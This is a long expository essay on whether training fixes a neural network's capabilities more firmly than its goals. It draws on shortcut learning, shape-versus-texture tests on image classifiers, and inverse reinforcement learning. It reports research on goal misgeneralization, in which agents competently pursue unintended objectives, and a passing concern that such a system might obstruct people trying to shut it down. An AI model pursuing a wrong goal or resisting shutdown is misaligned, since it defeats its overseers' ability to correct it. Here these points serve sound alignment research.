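# Whether the boundary between a learned capability and a learned goal is well defined

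## The distinction between capabilities and goals, and the claim that rests on it

In research on artificial intelligence, a system's capabilities are what it can do, and its goals are what its behaviour aims at. A chess program's ability to find strong moves is a capability, while its goal might be to win or to prolong the game. People easily make this distinction when talking about each other, and writers on AI safety apply it to neural networks, the large mathematical functions behind most current AI systems. But nobody writes a capability or a goal into a network by hand. Both come from the same training on the same data and are stored in the same set of numbers, so it isn't obvious that there is a line between them. This matters because a well-known argument about the danger of advanced AI relies on the claim that training settles what a system can do much more firmly than what it aims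 at, which requires some way to tell capabilities from goals.

### How training picks a model

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". The output depends on the network's parameters, which are often millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training usually starts from random parameters, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, scores the outputs, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the score. In supervised learning, the examples come with right answers, and the score measures how well the outputs match them. In reinforcement learning, the network's outputs are actions, such as moves in a video game, and the score is the reward they produce.

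*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses one notation for both cases. Each setting θ of the parameters gives a function f_θ, and training selects among these functions by their score s(f_θ, D_train) on the training data D_train. If two settings θ₁ and θ₂ both do well on those data, the score doesn't favour either one. The result of training then depends on chance, such as the random starting point, and on the network's inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies towards some solutions over others.

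Two settings can easily do equally well, because most training data contain more than one cue, meaning a feature of the input that predicts the right answer in training. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. So at least three cues gave the right answer every time: shape, the number of white pixels, and location. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures of the same sort, but did no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location.

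Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that, like the location rule, passes ordinary tests but fails harder ones. Shortcuts also occur well outside toy problems. One network trained to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token visible in the image, and combined that with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

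The move from the old hospitals to the new ones is a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs the model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. Ordinary testing doesn't involve a shift, because developers test on a random part of the data that they held back from training, so the cues that worked in training also work in the test.

A simple linear model shows the difficulty. Suppose each picture has a shape cue *s* and a texture cue *t*, each equal to +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant, and the two always agree in training. The model computes w_s·s + w_t·t, and its target is +1 for cats and −1 for elephants. Every pair of weights with w_s + w_t = 1 hits the target exactly, from (1, 0), which uses only shape, to (0, 1), which uses only texture. More pictures of the same kind would not help to choose between them. But for a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of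 an elephant, *s* is +1 and *t* is −1, so the output is w_s − w_t. The shape-only model outputs +1 and the texture-only model outputs −1. A test on such inputs, where cues that agreed in training indicate different answers, is called a cue-conflict test.

Underdetermination here means that the training data fit several learned systems that behave differently on new inputs. Machine-learning researchers mostly call this "underspecification". D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has a whole space of solutions.

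### Two ways to fail

Engineers usually measure how well a system copes with distribution shift by a single quantity, the drop in its performance. In a new situation, a system may break and do nothing sensible, or it may competently pursue an objective other than the one that training scored. Both failures lower the score, so a single quantity doesn't distinguish them. Mikulik's note *2-D Robustness* (2019) proposed using two axes instead, which he tentatively labelled "capabilities" and "alignment" (the match between the system's objective and the intended one). Later papers call the first failure capability misgeneralization and the second goal misgeneralization.

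Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. In a simulated 3D world, the agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it can follow an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. In another test, they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent avoided every obstacle and followed that bot, collecting penalties even though it could observe them. The stuck agent would score around zero, while the agent that followed the wrong bot scored much lower because it could still navigate well.

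Mikulik cares about the distinction because a system that breaks down does limited damage, whereas one that stays capable while pursuing the wrong thing might, if capable enough, obstruct people who try to shut it down. He concludes that more robustness is not always better, and that for some systems it would be better if they became totally confused in new situations. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make the same point with a system that has two separate learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions would probably mean fewer breakdowns. But if the ratings are systematically wrong, better predictions can make the outcome worse, because the system plans more skilfully towards the wrong result. A developer who misdiagnoses the failure may therefore apply a remedy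 that does harm.

One-dimensional robustness can be measured clearly by comparing performance on the training objective before and after the shift. Mikulik acknowledged that there was no "obvious way to ground" his two axes in measurable quantities, and he offered them as an intuitive framing.

Readers of the note questioned this point. One suggested measuring capability by inferring from the system's behaviour in the new situation what reward it seems to pursue, training a fresh system on that reward, and counting the training steps the fresh system needs to do equally well. Another asked for an example of a pure capability failure, was given a mistake by an image classifier, and asked why that counts as a failure of capability if the objective is to "classify pandas accurately". The best answer in the thread came from someone who works on robots that plan by search. Such a robot can have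 the right reward function written into it by hand and still do badly in a new setting because the search is too hard for it, and in that case it seems natural to blame capability. The same person conceded that for agents with biases there seems to be no very principled way to divide capabilities from preferences in general. The distinction is also easier to draw for the robot than for a trained image classifier, because the robot's designers wrote its goal and its planner as separate pieces, while the classifier has no such separation.

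### The asymmetry claim and the objection to it

The asymmetry claim says that training data largely fix a system's capabilities but leave its goals underdetermined. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to go badly. He argues that questions about what the world is like, or what an action will bring about, have something like a single answer. A system with a wrong answer makes wrong predictions and scores worse, so training corrects it. The choice of a goal, by contrast, has "unbounded degrees of freedom". A goal that agrees with the intended one on every training case scores just as well, however far the two diverge elsewhere, so training doesn't correct it. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), pictures good capabilities as a well that many kinds of training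 slide a system into, and says that the well has "a free parameter", which is what the system optimises for. Both writers support the claim with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured only reproduction, but it produced people who can reach the Moon and who use contraception. Others dispute the claim, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities.

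Shortcuts are the basis for an objection to this claim. The pneumonia network scored well in training and on held-back scans, yet it lacked the ability its developers thought they were measuring. Reality did not "hit back", to use Yudkowsky's phrase, because relying on recognising the hospital did not hurt the network's accuracy on scans from the hospitals in the data. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks several times with the same design and data, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random starting point. The networks did equally well on held-back data but differed on tests that probed particular weaknesses. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. If the data alone had rewarded a bad cue, one would expect every run to go wrong in the same way. The variation between runs suggests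 that the data did not determine what the networks learned. Capabilities therefore seem to be underdetermined too, which makes the claimed asymmetry between capabilities and goals at least smaller than proposed.

### The dilemma that texture bias poses

The objection assumes that a shortcut is a failure of capability, so the boundary between capabilities and goals matters here. The clearest case is texture bias, an image classifier's tendency to classify by texture when texture and shape point to different classes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reported that a standard classifier labelled a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant "Indian elephant", while people in the same tests nearly always went by shape.

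One could interpret texture bias as an inability. The classifier never learned to recognise a cat by its shape, or learned to do so only weakly, even though its training pictures clearly showed the shapes of cats. On this interpretation, texture bias counts against the asymmetry claim, because a classifier can score highly on the training data with or without the ability.

But perhaps the classifier can detect both shape and texture and goes by texture when they conflict, which would be a preference among cues. The training pictures seldom put the two cues in conflict, so they never determined which should win, and the classifier ended up aiming at something slightly different from what its makers intended. On this reading, texture bias is another underdetermined goal, and a defender of the asymmetry claim can cite it as support.

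So the same behaviour on the same pictures is evidence for or against the claim, depending on how we label it. The toy model above shows why the label is hard to assign. A single number, w_s = 0, describes both a model that cannot use shape and one that can but gives it no weight. Real networks have far more internal structure, which may distinguish the two readings, but the wrong answers alone don't.

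Both defenders and critics of the asymmetry claim could cheat through how they classify cases. A defender who classifies everything that training leaves open as a goal makes the claim true by definition. A critic can redescribe any wrong goal as a missing ability to tell the intended target from its stand-ins.

The literature is also unsettled on whether failures like texture bias are failures of capability or of goal. In their paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues warn against confusing performance on a dataset with an "underlying ability", which is a term for capability. But they also say that networks do generalise, only not "in the intended direction", which sounds much more like a goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a yellow gem and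 a red line. It usually chose the gem, which matched the yellow line in colour but not shape. This is similar to choosing texture over shape, and they class it as a failure of goal, provided that the designer wanted lines. They also say that the two kinds of failure are difficult to tell apart in supervised learning, which is how image classifiers learn. They hope the distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, where a capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and a goal to understanding what earns reward. An image classifier does not act in an environment, so this version of the distinction can't be applied to texture bias.

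### Different in kind, or in degree

The claim also comes in a strong and a weak form, and people do not always say which one they mean.

If the way training underdetermines goals differs in kind from the way it underdetermines capabilities, then something must constrain capabilities that has no counterpart for goals. It would have to be something like Soares's well, a common structure that many training tasks reward and that pulls different systems towards the same skills, with nothing similar pulling them towards the same aims. The finite number of training examples can't explain the difference, because finitely many examples leave any function open, including the one that recognises cats. Nor are goals beyond the reach of data, since in the toy model a single labelled picture with conflicting cues fixes both weights. The claim that the two differ in kind is circular unless we can draw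 the boundary between them without first looking at what training left open. A clear case of a general skill that training left as open as any goal would seriously weaken the claim.

A weaker claim is that capabilities and goals differ only in degree. Training would underdetermine both, but goals more so, and how much more could vary with the data and the network's design. Some work already treats underdetermination as a matter of degree. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the training data that yield different predictions on shifted data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* finds that a network's choice among cues depends on how reliably each one predicts the answer and how easily the network can extract it, both of which come in degrees. The weaker claim could hold even if the boundary between capabilities and goals were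 blurred, provided that enough cases fell clearly on one side or the other. It would need a common scale for how underdetermined capabilities and goals are, and a single counterexample would barely weaken it. If texture bias proved to be an inability, it would be one case on the capability side and would not settle the overall comparison.

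## What image classifiers choose when shape and texture conflict

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures for their paper on texture bias, including the cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or, for man-made things, many bottles side by side. Both sets covered the same 16 everyday categories. They then gave the objects these textures using a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture in the visual style of another. They excluded pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category from the analysis.

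Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right answer and gave instructions that didn't favour shape or texture. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, classified the same pictures. The researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes, such as "tabby cat", onto the 16 categories.

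The result is a number called shape bias:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of pictures that a person or network assigns to the shape's category, and n_t is the number assigned to the texture's. Any other answer, such as "dog" for the cat with elephant skin, is excluded. People scored 95.9%. Among the networks, AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

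The networks mostly went by texture when the pictures offered both cues. This looks like a preference, but the test can't rule out that they went by texture because they were poor at anything else. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly, which was a better check for texture than for shape. A patch of elephant skin has no elephant outline, so a network that classified it correctly could evidently go by texture alone. The photograph of the cat had both a cat's fur and a cat's outline, so a network could classify it correctly without using the outline.

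Geirhos and colleagues also tested shape with little or no texture, by turning the object photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges. People and networks both recognised nearly all the original photographs and their greyscale versions. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was larger still on line drawings. This is evidence that the networks were unable to use shape well, because there was no competing texture for them to go by. But silhouettes and line drawings differ from the natural photographs the networks were trained on, so the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar, even if they had learned something about shape. Geirhos and colleagues point out this confound, and built the cue-conflict pictures to look more like natural images because of it.

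In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told a new group of people to ignore shape and click on the texture, but the group still showed a substantial shape bias. People recognised the pure texture pictures almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in setting shape aside, which the group found very hard. A lopsided score on these pictures can therefore reflect difficulty ignoring one cue rather than a preference for it, even in someone who recognises the other cue well.

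### Same network, different pictures

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, including the background, while the object's shape takes up only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this imbalance was biasing the results. They tested one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, changing only the pictures and keeping the scoring the same. First they masked everything outside the object with white. Then they also shrank the object, reasoning that the textured area falls with the square of the object's size, while edge length falls only in proportion to it.

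They report the shape bias and the share of pictures that the network answered by either cue. Multiplying the two gives the share of all pictures answered by shape and by texture:

| Test pictures | Shape bias | Answered by shape | Answered by texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Background masked | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| Masked, half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
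| Masked, quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Making the background white tripled the network's shape answers, which could not have happened if the network had learned nothing about shape. This rules out total inability, at least for this network, and favours preference. But it is an odd preference, because it depends on how much of each cue the picture contains. If the toy model from the previous section weights shape and texture equally, but the texture signal is three times as strong, its output follows texture. The texture answers on the original pictures might have arisen in much the same way.

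Wolff and Wolff found a similar pattern in small networks they trained themselves. Each class in the training pictures had two marks, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, and the test pictures combined marks from different classes. The networks tended to classify by whichever mark covered more pixels. Swapping the large marks with the small ones reversed which marks the networks relied on more, and whether a mark was a shape, a texture or a colour made no difference.

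The masking experiment doesn't show how well the network can recognize shapes. A white background also makes the outline stand out, so even a network that needs clean outlines to recognize shapes would improve. And style transfer keeps some contours inside the object, so a "shape" answer might come from an eye or a wheel. The original paper offers some evidence for this. When Geirhos and colleagues filled plain silhouettes with a texture, which removes the object's inner contours, the networks still leaned towards texture, though less strongly than on the style-transfer pictures.

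Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background gradually and borrowed their test from child psychology. In the original test, a psychologist shows a child an object with a made-up name, then asks which of two other objects has the same name, one matching in shape or one matching in texture. To test a network, the researchers recorded the activations in its next-to-last layer for all three pictures and counted the match with activations more similar to the first picture's as the network's choice. This method counts every trial, including those the ratio would drop.

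An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labels chose shape 2% of the time with the full textured background and just over half the time with a white background. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, chose shape slightly more than half the time with the full background and nearly 100% of the time with the white one. Several other networks chose shape between 70% and 80% of the time with the white background. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so their different scores must come from how they were trained.

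These scores are weaker evidence of ability. Tartaglini and colleagues also tested untrained ResNet-50s with random parameters, and these were shape-biased too. An untrained network hasn't learned to recognise anything, so something else must be producing its score. One possible cause was pixel overlap, since the matching shapes were in the same place in both pictures. Every network still scored above chance when the researchers moved the objects to random positions. But when they also used new shapes and textures, the untrained ResNet-50 fell to chance, while three trained networks scored above their untrained versions. That comparison is better evidence that training taught those three something about shape. It doesn't show that they would use it to name an object, because the test compares internal activations rather than the labels the networks assign.

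### Removing one cue at a time

When shape and texture conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous cue without depending on it in ordinary pictures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured the remaining accuracy. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the form of an ear. For texture, they used a smoothing filter that blurs surface detail but mostly spares edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of the earlier icons, which showed outlines and might have nudged people towards shape.

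The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

| | Shuffled 3×3 | Shuffled 6×6 | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks have no built-in texture bias and rely mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. When they weakened two cues at once, a ResNet-50 did best with only shape remaining, worse with only texture, and very poorly with only colour. This is evidence that the network can use shape of some kind, which favours the preference reading of texture bias. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy when texture is smoothed can evidently use other cues.

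The comparison between 28 and 80 is weaker than it looks because the two treatments remove different amounts of signal. By the paper's own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. Some of the difference may reflect how much more the shuffle removed. The paper does say that its treatments reduce cues without eliminating them.

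Like silhouettes, shuffled pictures are unfamiliar, and they also contain straight seams that photographs don't have. To test the effect of the seams alone, the researchers drew the seams from an 8×8 shuffle on the unshuffled picture. The ResNet-50 with basic training scored 0.54 on these pictures, against 0.07 on the shuffled ones. So the seams alone lower the score a lot, but breaking up the shapes lowers it far more.

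The small loss under the 3×3 shuffle also doesn't show that the networks can't use an object's overall shape. People lost even less, and they can see whole objects. Removing a cue measures only whether a system needs it, and a system may be able to use a cue it doesn't need.

The cues a network relies on also vary with its training data. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of images. Networks trained on satellite images lost a lot of accuracy when texture was smoothed, and those trained on medical images generally depended more on colour. These results would fit either reading, since a network could leave a cue unused because it never learned to use it or because another cue worked better.

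### What the ratio hides

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. In the masking experiment, when Wolff and Wolff went from half size to quarter size, shape bias rose slightly even though the share of pictures that the network answered by shape fell from 50% to 38%.

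Kim and colleagues stored the parameters of several ResNets at decreasing precision, from 32 bits down to 2. The networks became less accurate, but their shape preference on the cue-conflict pictures increased. On a new set of pictures that the researchers built, the networks got worse at recognizing both shape and texture. A rising shape bias can therefore mean that a network's ability to recognize texture is declining faster than its ability to recognize shape.

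They also doubt that the original pictures show both cues clearly enough. Convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) named the shape on an average of 4% of the pictures and the texture on 21% when they could answer with any ImageNet class. Restricting the possible answers raised these figures to 20% and 30%, partly because it turned a network's second or third guess into its answer. People also had trouble, and often disagreed about which texture they were looking at.

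Their replacement uses pictures that each show one cue as purely as possible. A network gets 1 point for ranking the right class first among all classes, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Its shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture pictures. By this method, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, or almost none, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures.

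This is useful evidence about ability, but "preference" now means something different. Kim and colleagues compute it as one sensitivity divided by the sum of both, which compares how well a network recognises each cue when the other isn't competing with it. A network could score equally on both and still follow texture whenever the two conflict. The preference reading of texture bias describes that behaviour, so the 0.49 doesn't count against it. The classes also differ, with clocks and hourglasses among the shape classes and strawberries and brain coral among the texture classes. So doing well on both doesn't show that a network can recognise the same object, say a cat, by either cue.

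### Newer networks and direct tests of shape

Image classifiers still tend to favor texture over shape, though how strongly depends on their training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that typical networks have a shape bias between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with about 0.96 for adults and 0.90 for four-year-olds. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that were blurred, pale and low in contrast at first and gradually became clearer, roughly as a child's vision does. One version reached 0.90, higher than any other network they tested, including large models that handle both pictures and text.

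A milder version had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65%, while the same architecture with ordinary training had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63%. Accuracy on ordinary images evidently doesn't determine which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. The two networks saw different versions of their training pictures, though, so the comparison doesn't show that identical data can lead to different results.

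*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on a new set of smaller images in which shape and texture conflict. Standard networks still relied mostly on texture, while those trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that generative models, which learn what images look like as well as how to label them, relied more on shape than traditional convolutional networks did. Its results also varied a lot between object categories, which a single average hides.

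These scores all compare shape with texture, so they can't measure how well a network recognises shape on its own. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both pictures. A network that only tallied the pieces would give the same answer twice and fail. Guessing among the nine categories succeeds on about 1% of pairs.

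Across 86 networks, the scores ranged from near zero to nearly the human level. Methods that greatly raise shape bias, such as training on stylised pictures, brought little or no improvement on this test. So a network can become much more shape-biased without getting much better at recognising how an object's parts fit together. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict the scores either. Two networks of the same basic design got 76% and 75% on ImageNet, but one recognised 24% of the pairs and the other 78%. The one that recognised 78% had learned from pictures paired with text, so here too the training differed.

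Low scores on the anagrams are more direct evidence of inability than any result from the conflict tests, because both pictures in a pair have the same texture. Large models that take instructions have also done badly on a related test, in which the objects and scenery in a picture together form a hidden shape. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o found the shape in 15% of pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%, even with a prompt to look for it. Both systems are now old, and newer ones may do better.

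Even the anagram results don't rule out a preference. The anagrams are computer-generated paintings, so unfamiliarity may again explain some of the failures. A network could also detect how the pieces are arranged but give more weight to what each piece looks like, and so give the same answer to both pictures and fail the pair.

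## Why choices alone cannot separate inability from preference

The tests on image classifiers left both readings of texture bias open. Better pictures remove some of the ambiguity, but there is a mathematical argument that even a record of what a system does on every possible input doesn't determine how much of its behaviour comes from its goal and how much from its competence. To separate the two, we have to assume something that we can't learn from the behaviour.

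### What more situations can settle

The argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which takes behaviour, such as a person's driving, and looks for the reward that the person seems to be pursuing. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Usually many rewards fit the behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two sources of this ambiguity.

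Amin and Singh call one kind of ambiguity representational unidentifiability. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which action is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward that is the same in every state makes all behaviour equally good, so no observation can rule out that the agent has no preferences. No experiment removes this kind of ambiguity, but they regard it as superficial.

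The other source, experimental unidentifiability, arises when the situations observed so far don't distinguish between rewards that really differ. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square *y* a little and go through *y* whenever a shortest path to *x* allows it. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away.

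More varied situations can remove this second ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose where each action leads can recover the agent's rewards as precisely as desired, apart from the constant and the scale. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering direct choices between states. The agent then chooses between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, the certain state's reward is 30% of the way up from the worst reward to the best. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and notes that the ambiguity persists when a person and a machine work together on only one task.

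A cue-conflict test is an experiment of this sort, since it separates a classifier that aims at shape from one that aims at texture.

However, the proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every maze. If a mouse goes to *y* because it can't remember the way to *x*, anyone using the method will conclude that the mouse values *y* more. For image classifiers, this assumption rules out inability as an explanation before any images are tested, because an optimal classifier that answers "elephant" must have been aiming at texture.

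### When competence is unknown too

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without knowing how competent the agent is. They had people in mind, who often make systematic mistakes, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the agent in two parts. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blind spots, so it represents capability, while R represents the goal. The observer sees only π, but Armstrong and Mindermann make an assumption in the observer's favor: the observer knows π perfectly, including what the agent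 would do in states it has never been in, so further observation would add nothing.

For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

A classifier fits this scheme if pictures are the states and labels are the actions. All of the following pairs produce exactly the same labels from a texture-biased classifier:

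| What the reward function rewards | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Naming the texture | Competently picks the label with the most reward |
| Naming the shape | Tries to do the same, but reads shape badly and relies on texture |
| Nothing | Outputs these labels whatever the reward |
| Giving exactly the labels that the classifier gives | Picks the label with the most reward |
| Giving any label except those | Picks the label with the least reward |

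The first two rows are the preference reading and the inability reading. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate pairs, and nobody would seriously propose them to describe a classifier or a person. The third row attributes all of the behavior to the planner, and the fourth attributes all of it to the reward. The fifth reverses both the planner and the reward of the fourth.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who acts on the inferred goal. Suppose a machine tries to help a person by maximising what it takes to be the person's reward. Its regret is the value the person loses because the machine doesn't follow the best policy for their true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem that, for any policy the machine could follow, some reward function makes the regret at least half its maximum possible value. Since the person's behaviour rules out no reward function,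 their true reward could be that one.

### Why preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that choosing the simplest theory cannot separate inability from preference. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

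The argument begins with a lower limit on complexity. A planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour π cannot be much simpler than π itself, because a program needs only a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function and get π.

Next, they show that the degenerate pairs are close to that limit. Each adds a little code to the program for π. The third row of the table adds a reward function that is zero everywhere. The fourth adds a reward of 1 for the action that π would take and 0 for any other, plus an instruction to choose the action with the highest immediate reward. The fifth adds two minus signs to the fourth. Suppose the shortest program for π is a million bits long and each addition is about a hundred. Then no pair is much shorter than a million bits, and the degenerate pairs are only a few hundred bits longer than that.

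Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate pairs, and they give reasons to support this. The sensible pair has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair has to separate taste from bias in each offer. The degenerate pairs don't need this information, because they describe an agent that either never falls short or falls short at every step. People also disagree about which choices are rational, which suggests that the sensible pair contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

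This last step is the weakest. The sensible pair may be very complex, but that only matters if there is a simpler way to produce the same behaviour. If a brain combines something like desires with something like planning, the shortest program for its behaviour might do the same, and then the sensible pair would be about as simple as any pair could be. The degenerate pairs are near the minimum, but the argument doesn't show that they are simpler than the sensible one. We could make a similar construction in physics by replacing the laws of nature with a "law" that just lists everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

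This objection doesn't affect another part of the result. For any pair (p, R), including the sensible one, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p, −R) gives the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. The new pair describes a person who wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and always fails to get it. Describing this pair adds only a few symbols, so simplicity gives the sensible pair a slight advantage at best. More data can't increase that advantage because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that make identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever is observed.

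Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the degenerate pairs near the minimum, with a small technical change to how the planner reads the reward. Limiting the complexity of just the planner, or just the reward, doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not a pair that uses the third row of the table for some situations and the fourth for the rest. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0". It therefore needs a "reasonable" language, which has no agreed definition.

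Every pair that fits predicts the same behaviour, so none of this makes behaviour harder to predict. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains that the aim of ascribing preferences here is to find out what people want so that someone can satisfy those wants, rather than to predict people better. Similarly, both sides of the dispute over the asymmetry claim could agree about every label a classifier will ever give and still disagree about whether its texture bias is a failure of capability.

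### Two classifiers that choose alike

A noisy version of the earlier toy model shows how far a behavioural test can go and what it assumes. As before, +1 stands for a cat and −1 for an elephant, but the classifier's readings of shape and texture now include independent random noise. The classifier multiplies the shape reading by 0.2 and the texture reading by 0.8, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive.

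Model A's noise has a standard deviation of 2 on shape and 1 on texture. Its weights are the most accurate possible because they are proportional to one over the variance, which is 1/4 for shape and 1 for texture. Model B uses the same weights, but its noise has a standard deviation of 1 on both readings, so favouring texture does not make it more accurate.

For a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, the total averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in both models. Its standard deviation is √(0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1) ≈ 0.89 for A and √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.82 for B. If the noise is normally distributed, A chooses texture about 75% of the time and B about 77%. A cue-conflict test would need thousands of pictures to tell the models apart reliably, and even then it wouldn't show which one is worse at detecting shape.

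A test with shape alone separates them easily:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses texture when the cues conflict | 75% | 77% |
| Right when it has only the shape reading | 69% | 84% |
| Right when the texture reading is pure noise but still counts | 59% | 60% |

The second row suggests that A's apparent preference comes from an inability, while B can read shape well and gives it little weight anyway.

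The last row shows why the test works less well on real networks. In the second row, the texture reading disappears and the classifier uses shape. But a real network given a black silhouette still processes the flat black surface. If its texture reading becomes noise around zero and keeps its weight of 0.8, both models do badly and score almost the same. A low score on silhouettes could therefore come from either kind of model. Silhouettes are also unfamiliar, which may make the shape reading noisier than on a photograph.

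The test also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its shape reading. A third model, C, could have a shape reading as clean as B's but add independent random noise to it, with a standard deviation of √3, before using it. Variances of independent noise add up, so the result has a variance of 1 + 3 = 4, the same as in A. Models A and C then behave identically on every possible input, including every single-cue test. Only someone who could look inside the models would find that C contains a good shape reading and A doesn't.

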